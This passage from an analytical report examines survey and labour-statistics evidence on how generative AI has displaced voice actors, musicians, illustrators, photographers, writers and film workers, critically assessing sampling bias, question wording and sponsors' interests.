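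Cuts in film spending and the move to social media together explain most of this. Large-scale replacement of workers by AI fits the industry figures but not the other two columns. A smaller effect, concentrated in graphic design and a few other fields, would fit all three.

Industry and occupation figures can differ widely even when they describe the same event. Suppose a studio with 100 employees closes, ten of them writers and designers whose work is highly exposed to AI. The industry loses 100 jobs, 90 of them in less exposed occupations such as carpentry and accounting. If the ten writers and designers go freelance, a household survey still counts them in their old occupations, so the number of exposed workers doesn't change.

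Comparing occupations can also hide damage that AI does. If people watch AI-generated videos instead of television dramas, the dramas' composers and actors both lose work, although composers have a high exposure score and actors a low one. Makridis's method would show no gap between them. Song generators present the same difficulty because they replace a whole production rather than one person's tasks within it.

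### The jobs that no occupation code isolates

These figures can't be used to test directly whether routine music and voice work is being automated first, because government statisticians don't count that work separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups composers with music directors, who together held about 47,300 jobs in 2024. Religious, civic and similar organisations accounted for 55% of those jobs, self-employed workers for 26%, performing arts companies for 10% and schools for 5%. Composers of jingles and stock music mostly work for themselves, so most of them should be among the roughly 12,300 self-employed workers, a group that also includes songwriters and film composers.

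If a third of these self-employed people, about 4,100, earned their living from jingles and stock music and AI halved their income, average income across the occupation would fall by about 4%, assuming everyone had earned the same before. The payroll data wouldn't show any of the loss because they leave out the self-employed. The household survey's public files cover about 1% of the population, so they would include around 40 of these composers. A national study could easily miss the loss.

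Many other people who do this work aren't counted as composers because the survey assigns occupations by main job. A music teacher who sells stock tracks in the evenings counts as a teacher. Forty-seven percent of musicians and singers are self-employed, and no occupation code separates session singers from stars. Similarly, a narrator of safety videos may share a category with film actors.

Industry data have similar limits. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026) reports a single figure for film and music recording because the official monthly release groups them together. Palmedo and colleagues had to leave out independent artists because their industry code also covers spectator sports. Otis College has a sector for independent artists and managers, but its numbers come from unemployment insurance records, which generally exclude the self-employed.

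A fall in pay per piece is even harder to detect. If a narrator records as many training modules as before at three-quarters of the old price, her occupation, clients and hours stay the same. Only her earnings would show the change, and even those might not fall if she makes up the difference with teaching or stage work.

The statistics make it unlikely that AI had already moved beyond routine tasks and replaced large numbers of people across the exposed artistic occupations by 2024, since Makridis should then have found a clearer fall in their pay or jobs. But his results would look much the same whether AI had taken over most jingle writing or hardly any of it. Records of payments for each piece of work, such as a stock catalogue's payouts to its composers, could distinguish these two cases.

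## Surveys of musicians, composers and voice actors

Government statisticians don't count jingle writers or safety-video narrators separately, but trade bodies and music companies can ask them how AI has affected their work. These surveys measure fear of AI, use of it, or work lost to it, which are easy to confuse. A composer who fears for her income may not have lost a commission yet, and one who uses AI to clean up recordings may have lost nothing. Only respondents who say a client replaced them with AI are reporting displacement, and they may be wrong about the cause.

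### Voice actors who say they have lost work

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American non-profit, surveys the profession each year. In early 2026, 21% of respondents said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, up from nearly 15% the year before (NAVA, 2025). The 2026 figure comes from a press release still titled *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (NAVA, 2026).

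NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) collected 1,379 responses between 22 January and 22 February through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and a contact list of about 4,000 people. *The State of Voiceover* (2025) collected 1,305 responses that February through the same channels, with a list of about 3,000. Nobody knows how many people saw the posts but didn't respond. Even if every 2026 response had come from the contact list, about two-thirds of the people on it would not have responded.

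In *The State of Voiceover* (2024), NAVA asked, "Have you ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice?" It described the 2025 and 2026 results in similar terms, so the question has probably stayed much the same. Because the question covers any past job, a narrator who lost one in 2023 and none since would still answer yes in 2026. The 21% figure is therefore not the share who lost work in the past year. If the same people had answered in both years, the rise from 15% to 21% would mean that about 7% of those who had not lost a job to a synthetic voice by February 2025 (6 of every 85) lost one over the following year.

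The figure also counts people rather than jobs or money, so an actor who lost one telephone menu job counts the same as an actor who lost every e-learning client. NAVA's 2024 questions about AI didn't cover the type of job lost, and the 2026 press release gives no breakdown by type either. NAVA's survey therefore shows that losses are spreading but not whether they began with plain narration.

Despite losing work, most voice actors do not oppose the technology itself. In the 2025 survey, 60% said they would be open to someone ethically making a synthetic version of their voice. Respondents in 2026 commented that they would expect good pay for its use.

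### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

The word "knowingly" excludes actors who never learned why the work stopped. NAVA also asked in 2026 how people had found out. Some said the client had told them a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, which is good evidence of displacement. Others said a client's work had stopped with little or no notice, which is much weaker evidence because the client may have gone out of business or found a cheaper person. Others had heard a synthetic version of their own voice in use, which shows that somebody copied them but not that the user would otherwise have hired them.

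Public disclosure doesn't help voice actors much. Australian commercial radio's new code of practice, published in February 2026, has light rules on disclosing AI and exempts advertisements from them, according to *Generative-AI & the Australian Arts* (2026), a submission to the government from the Australian Association of Voice Actors. Erin Madeley, who runs the Australian media and arts union MEAA, said in 2025 that stations had used AI clones of radio hosts without telling listeners (MEAA's *Government urged to act on AI*). A voice actor may not realise that software is reading an advertisement on a former client's station.

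Undercounting and wrong attribution pull in opposite directions. Suppose L is the true share of actors who have lost work to a synthetic voice, n is the chance that such an actor notices, and b is the chance that an actor who lost nothing to AI blames it anyway. Then

reported share = L × n + (1 − L) × b

Very different true shares could produce the 21% that NAVA reported. The values of n and b here are invented.

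| Actors with a loss who notice it (n) | Actors without one who blame AI (b) | True share who lost work (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 36% |
| 70% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 15% | 8% |

Self-selection adds a separate error. NAVA campaigns to protect human voices, so actors with a grievance have more reason to fill in its form. If actors who had lost work were twice as likely to answer as other actors, the 21% of respondents reporting losses would mean a true share of about 12% of the profession. But actors who lost so much work that they quit have probably left the Facebook groups. If actors with losses were only half as likely to answer, the true share would be about 35%.

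NAVA recruited in the same way in both years, so these errors should have been roughly similar each time. That makes the rise more reliable than either year's figure. Some of the rise could still come from suspicion, because an actor whose client stops sending work is more likely to think of AI in 2026 than she was in 2025.

### Which voice work went first

AAVA gives the clearest account of the order in which voice work is being automated. It says that many successful Australian voice artists learned their craft on regional radio, internal corporate videos, e-learning and on-hold messages, and that generative AI has already taken many of these jobs. AI is now also taking advertising work for multi-million-dollar brands. This fits the claim that routine work goes first, because voice-overs for big brands are usually anonymous too. In AAVA's account, AI has moved from cheap routine work to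 expensive routine work but hasn't yet reached headline roles.

AAVA, which is lobbying for compulsory labels on AI content, doesn't say how many jobs disappeared or when. In the introduction to its own survey, *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), AAVA tells respondents that their answers will help it explain the industry's "genuine concerns" to the government, so they know which answers would be useful.

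Equity, the British performers' union, had earlier predicted a similar order. According to ArtsProfessional, its audio official, Liam Budd, named e-learning, telephone menus and call-waiting messages as the work most at risk, and said such work can make up a large part of a voice actor's income. This was his own judgement, as the union's survey at the time measured fear of AI, with 93% of the audio artists who responded seeing it as a threat to jobs in the performing arts. Budd's forecast and the later Australian account support each other because they name nearly the same jobs, but both come from organisations that represent the people at risk.

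Other British surveys provide less information about AI. The *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025), a voice-over directory's survey of its subscribers, found that 58% called the industry unhealthy, 30% were neutral and 12% called it healthy. The directory describes this as a more settled mood than the year before. But subscribers are still paying to look for voice work, so the survey will tend to miss the people worst hit.

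A University of Glasgow survey of audiovisual performers found that 19% had been asked for images or recordings to make a digital copy, and 8% had been copied without their consent. About 69% believed that initial fees were losing value. Falling fees would hurt even a narrator who kept all her clients, and NAVA's question about lost jobs wouldn't measure that. But the 69% figure reflects beliefs about fees in general, and pressures other than AI could also be lowering them.

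### Composers and songwriters: much fear, few counts of lost work

Collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers, have run the largest music surveys. PRS for Music, the British society, published a survey of more than 2,630 members in January 2026. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Harteam Moore, 2026) reports that 79% were worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points from 2023, and 76% agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods.

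Goldmedia, a Berlin consultancy, ran two earlier surveys for other societies. Its *AI and Music* report drew on more than 15,000 responses, collected in late 2023 from members of GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France. According to GEMA, 71% of respondents worried that creators might no longer be able to make a living from their work. For APRA AMCOS, the society for Australia and New Zealand, Goldmedia (2024) surveyed 4,274 members between 31 May and 20 June 2024. Of these, 82% had the same worry, according to CIAM's *APRA AMCOS AI and Music Report*.

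These percentages can't be used to rank countries by how badly AI is hurting their musicians. The PRS statement was about some harm to livelihoods, while the one in Australia and New Zealand was about losing the ability to make a living. More people should agree with the milder PRS statement, yet fewer did. The surveys also differ in date, country and who chose to respond. Fear was already widespread in 2023, when song generators with convincing vocals were only just arriving, which suggests that many respondents were answering about the future.

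The format of a question also affects the answers. When the audio software company Sonarworks asked producers and engineers to name their concerns, 77% chose a loss of originality or creativity and 42% chose job displacement. Some of the other 58% might well have agreed that AI could harm livelihoods if that had been the only question.

The Independent Society of Musicians (ISM), a British professional body, has tried to measure harm that has already happened. In 2025 it invited all musicians, composers and industry members to take a two-minute survey, advertised by The Unsigned Guide, on how generative AI was affecting careers and livelihoods. An open call on that subject attracts people who have something to report. The findings appeared in January 2026 in *Brave New World?*, a joint report by five creators' organisations. According to The Stage's *On the brink*, the report combines surveys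 the organisations conducted between 2023 and 2025.

The headline figure for musicians in that report also measures fear, with 73% believing that unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living (Complete Music Update, *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI*, 2026). *AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin, mentions musicians who described income cuts of up to 50% as generative AI replaced paid work, but a single musician's loss could account for that figure. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* lists the shares of illustrators, photographers and authors who had lost work, but gives only the fear figure for musicians. The ISM doesn't seem to have published a later figure, so British music has no equivalent of NAVA's 21%.

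*Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), a study by the music research newsletter Water & Music for the app company Moises, includes 983 people who earn money from music. They reported how AI, as an industry-wide trend, had affected their music income in the past 12 months, whether or not they used it themselves. Fewer than 4% said it had reduced their income, 26% said it had raised it and 56% saw no change.

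Moises is best known for software that splits songs into stems, and about 80% of the study's respondents were its users or followers. A stock composer who resents AI is unlikely to be among them. Recruitment probably explains much of the sharp contrast with the results of the ISM's open call, and both findings could be accurate for the people who answered.

### Which tasks musicians hand to AI

Surveys of use are more helpful for working out the order of automation because they cover individual tasks. Sonarworks commissioned the recording magazine *Sound On Sound* to survey almost 1,200 music creators, 43% of them producers and 21% audio engineers. *AI & Music Tech In 2026* (Inglis, 2026) calls the results representative because over 70% of respondents are professionals with more than a decade's experience. But experience doesn't make a sample representative, and the respondents chose to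 answer a magazine's questions about AI. Inglis discloses that Sonarworks now sells VoiceAI, a virtual vocalist.

This table compares the results with those from Water & Music, which asked AI users what they had used it for in the past 12 months. The last column gives those shares as percentages of all 1,525 respondents, since only 67% had used AI.

| Task | Sonarworks, all respondents | Water & Music, AI users | Water & Music, all respondents |
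|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up or restoring audio | 58% | not in top ten | |
| Splitting stems, isolating vocals | no figure | 71% | 47% |
| Generating accompaniment or backing tracks | no figure | 40% | 27% |
| Mixing | 38% | 32%, with mastering | 22%, with mastering |
| Mastering | 34% | | |
| Ideas for melodies or chords | no figure | 28% | 19% |
| Generating a full song from text | no figure | 24% | 16% |
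| Writing or editing lyrics | no figure | 22% | 15% |
| Composing tools | 21% | no figure | |

Technical tasks rank highest in both surveys, well ahead of composing and generating whole songs. Neither survey reports separate results for guide vocals or generated samples. They may not have been among the 17 tasks that Water & Music offered. If they were, fewer than 20% of AI users picked them, because the tenth most common task, converting audio to digital notes, was picked by 19.6%.

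Each sponsor has an interest in its result. The finding that producers welcome help with tedious work suits Sonarworks, and the popularity of stem separation suits Moises. But Tracklib, which sells samples made by people and has the opposite interest, found much the same order of tasks. In Tracklib's *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI*, 75% of the producers who used AI used it to separate stems. When Tracklib asked for opinions, 57% favoured assistive uses such as stem splitting and mastering, while 82% opposed generating full songs from text.

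Musicians may not automate tasks in the same order as their clients. Producers who enjoy writing music and get paid for it have good reason to automate noise reduction and keep doing the writing themselves. Like Gallup's polls of artists, these surveys leave out people such as the marketing manager who generates a whole jingle without hiring a composer.

Inglis reports that two-thirds of respondents to the Sonarworks survey expected AI to be able to generate and replicate electronic dance music and mainstream pop, and half expected the same of ambient and "functional" music. They thought film and game scores much less vulnerable, because a bespoke soundtrack is long and needs a recognisable compositional voice. They considered jazz, blues and classical music the safest. The high ranking of pop is only weak evidence against the claim, because the question was about styles of music, not the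 people who make it, and a pop star's income depends more on her fans than on her style.

### Why adoption figures run from 32% to 87%

Surveys give incompatible figures for the share of musicians using AI. The highest, 87%, comes from a LANDR survey of 1,200 people from its own community, reported in Ari's Take's *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*. LANDR sells samples, music distribution and AI mastering. Sonarworks found that about 21% used AI regularly and almost 49% were experimenting with it, according to Owsinski's *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech*.

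| Survey | People who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracklib | Producers | Currently using AI in music production | 32% |
| GEMA and SACEM | Members of two collecting societies, 2023 | Already using AI in making music | 35% |
| Water & Music | Mostly Moises users and followers | Any music-related use in the past 12 months | 67% |
| Owsinski on Sonarworks | Mostly producers and engineers | Regular use, or regular and experimental use | 21% or about 70% |
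| Ari's Take on LANDR | LANDR's own community | Use in their workflows in 2025 | 87% |

The highest figures for AI use come from companies that sell AI tools, mostly because their customers already use AI, as anyone who masters songs with LANDR does. Tracklib's customers go to it for recordings by people, so a low figure there is also unsurprising.

Survey results also depend on the time period covered and on what counts as using AI. A producer who split the stems of one song last March would answer yes to Water & Music, describe herself as experimenting to Sonarworks and perhaps answer no to Tracklib. Some musicians may not think of noise reduction as AI, while others will count every plug-in labelled as AI. In the Moises sample, 78% of professionals had used AI in the past year, compared with 60% of hobbyists, so a survey with a larger share of hobbyists would produce a lower total.

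The overall adoption rate matters less to the claim about routine work than which tasks people use AI for. A rise in adoption from 67% to 87% would have little effect on composers' incomes if all the new users were splitting songs into stems to practise the guitar.

### One musician's saving, another's lost fee

Musicians who use AI can take paid work from other musicians. A producer who buys a virtual vocalist keeps her own job and makes records more cheaply, so she would describe the tool as a help, but the singer she used to hire loses that work. Sonarworks advertises this saving, putting the price of a hired singer or musician at $200 to $500 a session (Sonarworks).

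Water & Music's survey has the only direct figure on this. Among AI users, 19.7% (about 200 people) said AI had helped them cut the cost of studio time or session musicians in the past year. If each had skipped one session at Sonarworks' prices, session players would have lost between $40,000 and $100,000. The real amount could be much larger or smaller, because the survey didn't ask how many sessions people skipped and some respondents may have saved only on studio hire.

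Surveys can miss these losses, as an invented example shows. Ten producers each book 12 guide vocals a year at $300, and six singers share the work equally, earning $6,000 each. Four of the producers then switch to a virtual vocalist. The singers lose 48 sessions a year, which costs each of them $2,400, or 40% of this income. A survey of the producers would find four who had cut their costs, but a survey of the singers might find no one who knew they had lost a job to AI, since producers who stop calling seldom explain why.

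Some evidence points against large hidden losses of this kind. Studio or session musician was the fourth most common role in the Moises sample, yet hardly anyone in the survey reported lower income. Some generated backing tracks must also have replaced nobody, because 44% of AI users used the technology to practise, and people don't usually hire a band to practise with. Another 29% said AI had helped them finish more tracks, some of which they might never have recorded if they had needed to pay players.

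Mixing and mastering engineers face the same problem. The Queen Mary University of London chart, drawn from a workshop with the Musicians' Union, lists AI platforms undercutting human sound engineers among its risks. About a third of Sonarworks' respondents use automatic mastering services. An engineer loses a fee when a small label uses such a service for singles it used to send out, but not when a home musician uses one for a song she would otherwise have mastered herself. The published figures don't separate these two cases.

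AI could raise or lower sales of samples. A producer who generates a drum loop doesn't buy one from a library. But stem separation, the most popular AI task among musicians, makes old recordings easier to sample, since a producer can extract the bass line without the vocals. The owner of the recording gains a sale if the producer pays for the licence. Otherwise, the software has mostly made it easier to take music without paying.

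Surveys of buyers avoid some of these difficulties, because buyers know what they stopped buying. *In Sync* (2026), from Berklee College of Music, surveyed more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, brand marketers and music supervisors through an outside firm that did not tell them who the client was. This is a better design than an open call from a trade body, though Adobe, which sells AI tools, supported the study. It found that AI use is growing among some creators, and that social platforms have overtaken traditional music libraries as the main source of music for videos. Stock composers who blame Suno for falling sales may therefore have lost customers who now choose songs inside the apps where they post.

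## Surveys and interviews in illustration, photography, writing, film and games

Music organisations have mostly measured worry about AI, while organisations of photographers, illustrators and translators have asked their members whether they have lost work to it. These groups also had reason to ask earlier. Image generators and ChatGPT reached the public in 2022, before software could produce a convincing song, so clients in these fields have had longer to change their habits.

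### How many people say they have lost work

*Brave New World?*, the joint report by five British creators' organisations, draws on surveys of about 10,000 people, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. Its percentages are not directly comparable across professions because the organisations asked different questions, in some cases about two years apart.

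According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, 36% of literary translators and 26% of the illustrators who belong to the Society of Authors (SoA) reported cancelled or redirected commissions. These figures match an SoA survey from January 2024, which The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* covered at the time. The survey received 787 replies. The SoA had 12,500 members and also invited other authors (Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*), so at most about 6% of those invited replied.

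The figures for photographers and other illustrators come from *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* by Isabelle Doran, who runs the Association of Photographers (AOP). She reports that 32% of illustrators have lost work, with an average loss of £9,262 each. The table also includes a separate University of Cambridge survey of novelists.

| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
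|---|---|---|---|
| Literary translators | January 2024 | Cancelled or redirected commissions | 36% |
| Illustrators in the SoA | January 2024 | Cancelled or redirected commissions | 26% |
| Photographers | September 2024 | Commissioned work lost to AI | 30% |
| Illustrators | By early 2025 | Work lost to AI | 32% |
| Photographers | February 2025 and January 2026 | Work lost to AI | 58% |
| Novelists | February to May 2025 | Lower income because of AI | 39% |
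| Authors | Date not given | Lower earnings because of AI | 86% |

Only the translators and the SoA's illustrators answered the same questions in the same month. Of the translators, 43% said their earnings had fallen, compared with 37% of the illustrators. With so few replies, the gap could be chance. If 100 people from each profession had answered, a difference of 10 percentage points would not be unusual even if losses were equally common in both.

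The 86% for authors is hard to believe beside the 39% for novelists. Publishers Weekly doesn't report how many people answered or how the SoA chose them. In the Cambridge survey, 85% of novelists expected their income to fall in future, so the 86% may partly reflect expected losses. Alternatively, the SoA's respondents may include many writers who live on journalism and commercial copy.

### Photographers

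The share of Association of Photographers (AOP) members who had lost work to generative AI rose from 30% to 58% in five months. That is surprisingly fast, since usable image generators had already been around for two years. Doran's article describes a smaller rise of 21%, but the AOP has since given 58% as its figure for February 2025. Part of the increase may be because different people answered the survey.

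About 600 of the AOP's 3,000 members replied to a survey in January 2026, and 58% of them said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Even if no one who didn't reply had lost work, that would be 348 people, or 12% of the membership, so 12% is the minimum share. The share among working photographers would be higher, because the membership also includes students, agencies and related businesses.

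The average reported loss changed more than the number of people affected, rising 142% from £14,400 in February 2025 to about £34,900 a year later. *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release from the Association of Photographers, misstates this as income being "down by 142%", which is impossible. PetaPixel reports that respondents' income rose by 10% over the year, even though the number of commissioned images they licensed fell by 65%.

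Both can be true if photographers measure their losses against what they think they would have earned without AI. Taken literally, 10% more income from 65% fewer images means that each image brought in about three times as much (1.10 / 0.35 = 3.1). That would happen if clients had stopped commissioning cheap pictures and kept commissioning expensive ones. But photographers also earn money in other ways, and an income rise among those who replied doesn't account for those who have left the profession.

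London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity* describes a union meeting where Doran said that most AOP members work in advertising, design and editorial. Some now have to pitch for jobs against AI proposals. People who see an advertisement rarely learn who took the photograph, so the client gives up little by dropping the photographer. The average loss of £34,900 suggests that some of these jobs were expensive. This fits the economic argument that skilled people unknown to the public can lose work early because replacing them saves clients the most.

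### Illustrators, and the clients who still want a person

Comparing illustrators who draw for publishers with those who draw for advertisers can show whether the type of client matters, since both groups compete with the same image generators. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, most of them in the United States, between October 2025 and January 2026. They checked the portfolios of those they recruited online to screen out impostors.

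Of these artists, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral. But 99% disliked generative AI, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a survey advertised as being about AI's effects on the workplace attracts people with strong complaints. The artists' comments about clients are more useful than the totals. One illustrator said that publishers "definitely discourage AI" and that advertisers discourage it less. Another artist wrote that art directors blacklist illustrators they catch using it. Freelancers reported that clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation, while pressure to use AI came mostly from formal employers who wanted faster work.

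Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026) found that around 60% of about 403 illustrators said AI had affected their work or income in the past 12 months, while 12% said it hadn't. Its industry figures ranged from 24% in publishing to 40% in motion and animation, with advertising, packaging and editorial work each at roughly a third. Creative Boom doesn't define these industry percentages. They are too far below 60% to be the share reporting any effect, so they probably count the illustrators who said AI had affected them "significantly".

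The order fits the claim about routine work, since a children's book has its illustrator's name on the cover and an animated explainer video usually doesn't credit its animator. Creative Boom describes the same numbers as "remarkably even". It is hard to say which reading is right without knowing how many respondents worked in each industry. If there were 40 in each, a gap of 16 points could easily be due to chance.

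*State of Illustration 2025* (The Daily Cartoonist, 2025) reports that children's publishing was still a strong market in 2025, and that median earnings in the United States and Britain were rising for full-time illustrators but falling for part-timers. Part-timers may depend more on small jobs that clients can now generate with AI, or illustrators who lost work may have become part-timers.

Two Japanese surveys give more detail about which tasks are affected. The newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association questioned about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that AI had reduced the income of 22% over the past year and increased that of 9%. Of those who had lost income, 40% said companies had replaced their orders with AI. One illustrator said companies had started to use AI for "generic icons or simple designs". Icons are uncredited,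 can be described in a sentence, and take only a few minutes to replace if they are bad.

A survey by the Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 replies, mostly from people who draw for a living. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that 89% saw AI as a serious threat to their livelihood, but only about 12% said it had lowered their earnings. According to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 9.3% of respondents reported losing between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% reported losing more than half.

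Illustrators' incomes were also falling before image generators became available. Median earnings of British visual artists have dropped by almost half since 2010, to £12,500, with similar declines among illustrators, photographers and fine artists (University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities*). Image generators were on the market for only the last part of that period, so some of the people who now blame AI are probably describing a decline that began before it.

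### Novelists and the work that pays for novels

Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing staff between February and May 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of the novelists had already lost income because of AI, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely.

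This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that credited authors are safe for now. The university's summary gives the loss of other work that supports novel writing as its example of lost income, and The Independent says this was "often" the cause. Collett says that most authors can't live on their novels and that freelance copywriting and translation are "rapidly drying up". Neither the summary nor The Independent gives the split between books and side work, so some of the 39% may have lost book sales.

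Side work matters because books pay so little. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. A novelist might make that from her books and another £13,000 from writing brochures. If she loses half the brochure work to a chatbot, her income falls by about a third, from £20,000 to £13,500, even though her book sales stay the same. She would be right to tell Collett that AI had cut her income, but the work she lost was uncredited.

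Some of the novelists also described direct competition, saying that AI-generated books were flooding the market. Some had found books on Amazon under their own names that they hadn't written. Forgers benefit from using names that readers recognize, so known authors are more exposed to this than copywriters, just as singers with a following attract cloned songs.

Collett also asked which kinds of fiction AI threatened most. Two-thirds of respondents, including agents and editors, called romance writers "extremely threatened", while 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. Respondents were making predictions about other people's work as well as their own. Their predictions make sense if romance readers want a familiar story more than a particular author, which would put some credited novelists closer to composers of stock music than to star singers. But many genre readers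 follow a favourite writer from book to book.

Translators had reason to feel the effect before novelists did, because clients were already using machine translation years before ChatGPT. The Society of Authors' figure also complicates the claim, because literary translators are often named in the books they translate. But many of them also translate contracts and websites, so the commissions they lost may not have been for literature.

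### Film and games

The evidence on film comes more from interviews and general attitudes than from counts. In 2024, the British research project CREAATIF held workshops and surveys with 335 creative workers, working with four unions that included Equity and Bectu, which represents film, television and theatre crews (Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future*). Of these workers, 73% thought generative AI was changing the quality of work and 68% felt less secure in their jobs, according to Rare Form Audio's *Generative AI impact on creative jobs*. The project found that freelancers faced the highest risks and that only a few employees reported improvements. It recruited through unions that were campaigning on the subject, and its finding on job security doesn't show which tasks producers have stopped paying for.

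*Generative AI in the creative sector*, a pilot study from Massey University by Carter, Foster and colleagues, is based on interviews in New Zealand in late 2025 with ten practitioners, including people who worked in cinematography, screen production, film composition and sound editing. The practitioners used AI mostly for administration, then for ideas, storyboards, script breakdowns, interview transcripts and mock-ups to show at a pitch. They hesitated to put its output into finished work without careful checking, and one said "you need humans for the higher-risk stuff".

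Audiences never see a storyboard, and the director can correct a bad one before shooting. A storyboard is the visual counterpart of a scratch track, and film-makers probably automate both because mistakes in them do little harm. Carter and colleagues found that much of the work their interviewees now did with AI was work the film-makers had previously done themselves, unpaid, to get a project finished, so the automation of storyboards doesn't necessarily mean that storyboard artists have lost much income.

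The closest figure for animation is Creative Boom's 40%, the highest of any industry it lists. It covers only illustrators who work in animation, not riggers, editors or most of the other people who work on an animated film.

The evidence is weakest for games. Studios hire concept artists to draw characters and places before modellers build them in 3D. Jiang and colleagues' survey includes concept artists but gives no separate figure for them. One 3D artist in the survey described receiving AI-generated images from clients as a starting point. If a game studio does the same, the generated image replaces the concept drawing, but the modeller keeps the job. Concept art is plausibly the first game task to be automated, because players never see most concept drawings and image generators could produce fantasy characters early on. A few comments can't show how often this happens.

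### Why images and text came before sound

The table below lists the work that seems to have been automated first in each industry. The entries for film and games are better read as hypotheses.

| Industry | Work that clients replaced early | What made it easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Icons and simple designs | No named author, short brief, good tools from 2022 |
| Photography | Commissioned pictures for advertising and design | Viewers don't know the photographer, good tools from 2022 |
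| Writing | Copywriting | No named author, ChatGPT from late 2022 |
| Translation | Commercial texts, perhaps some books | Machine translation existed before ChatGPT |
| Film | Storyboards, pitch material, transcripts | Low cost of error, since audiences never see them |
| Games | Perhaps early concept drawings | Low cost of error, good tools from 2022 |

When the tools arrived explains much of the difference between industries. Over a third of literary translators had lost commissions by January 2024, and 30% of photographers had lost work by September 2024. The share of voice actors who had lost work reached 21% only in early 2026. If the order depended only on how anonymous the work is, voice work for telephone menus and safety videos should have been automated at least as early as advertising photography, where mistakes are often far more expensive. The comparison is rough because each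 organisation surveyed its own members and worded its own question.

A survey can't establish that routine work goes first by showing that illustrators have lost more than composers. The difference may exist only because Midjourney, an image generator, came out before Suno, a music generator. Comparisons within one field are safer, because everyone faces the same tool. Illustrators working for publishers seem to have done better than those working for animators, and novels have so far been less affected than brochures, though neither result is firm. The smaller drop in comic artists' posts on Pixiv suggests that a need for consistency can also protect work.

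Clients can also reverse the order in which tasks are automated. Conventions that sell independent artists' work often ban AI images, and a print-maker in Jiang and colleagues' survey said the spread of AI pictures had brought more customers. In the Nikkei survey, 24% of respondents had met clients who required proof that they hadn't used AI. These buyers want work made by a person, so artists who can provide it may keep even fairly simple jobs.

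### The career ladder

Losing routine work may also damage headline roles later, even if AI never becomes good enough to do them. New photographers, illustrators and film crew learn their trade on small jobs. For example, a beginner photographer might improve by shooting product catalogues, meet an art director through that work, and get a campaign five years later. If clients generate the catalogues with AI, the beginner misses the fee, the practice and the introduction, and the industry has fewer experienced people to choose from when the present ones retire.

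The established practitioners Carter and colleagues interviewed felt secure in their own jobs, but thought AI was most likely to displace the low-paid or unpaid work through which people build credentials and contacts. One called it "the work people do to get a foot in the door" (Massey University, *Pilot study shows generative AI use in creative industries impacts entry level*, 2026). Some in larger organisations said that outside photographers and videographers may have been getting fewer quick, low-value jobs.

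None of the ten interviewees could point to a paid role in their own organisation that AI had removed. Carter, who had expected a "bloodbath" after reading about other countries, called this one of the most surprising findings. Many interviewees thought that the pandemic, tight budgets and clients' new in-house design teams had done more damage than AI. The interviewees were already established, so the study doesn't show how many beginners failed to get started. Carter and colleagues call research on early-career workers the most urgent next step.

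Individual employers have a good reason to automate entry-level work, because the benefit of training a beginner mostly goes to whoever hires that person later. Gwen Isaac, a film-maker and one of the study's researchers, called her own situation a "double bind". AI tools help her small, inexperienced teams, but when she doesn't subcontract a task, somebody misses a first job. That person loses out only if she could have paid them. Some interviewees said AI let them do projects that would otherwise have cost too much, and those projects wouldn't have trained any beginners if they hadn't been made.

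The argument that routine work trains people for more ambitious work is stronger for some careers than for others. Australian voice actors say they learned on regional radio and corporate videos, where routine jobs use the same skill as prominent ones. Writing brochures teaches a novelist less about writing novels, and if she loses that work, she loses the income that gives her time to write them. An illustrator who draws icons falls somewhere between the two.

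AI may also open new routes into creative work. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that the number of American job advertisements for creative professionals rose over six months, and that employers asked more explicitly for AI skills. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, a study of 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training for creative work, concludes that newcomers use AI to get into crafts they couldn't yet practise. A student who can't light a scene or play the drums can now make a presentable short film alone, and perhaps find an audience or an employer with it.

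Adobe sells these AI tools, and its evidence does not settle the main question. Six months is too short to distinguish a trend from normal fluctuations in hiring. Job advertisements also miss the informal starter work that Carter's interviewees had in mind, which people usually get through someone they know. A rise in postings for experienced staff with AI skills would also be consistent with the pessimistic view.

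Rod McNaughton, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Auckland, argues that universities will have to provide more practical work as firms provide less, though he doubts they can solve the problem alone (McNaughton). A course can give students supervised practice, but they pay for it, whereas the catalogue job paid a little. Some beginners may leave the field. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about younger artists who were giving up because they saw no future in art, and 6% of respondents to the Nikkei survey had decided to stop creative work or were considering closing their business.

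## Case reports from music: advertisements, stock music, sync and samples

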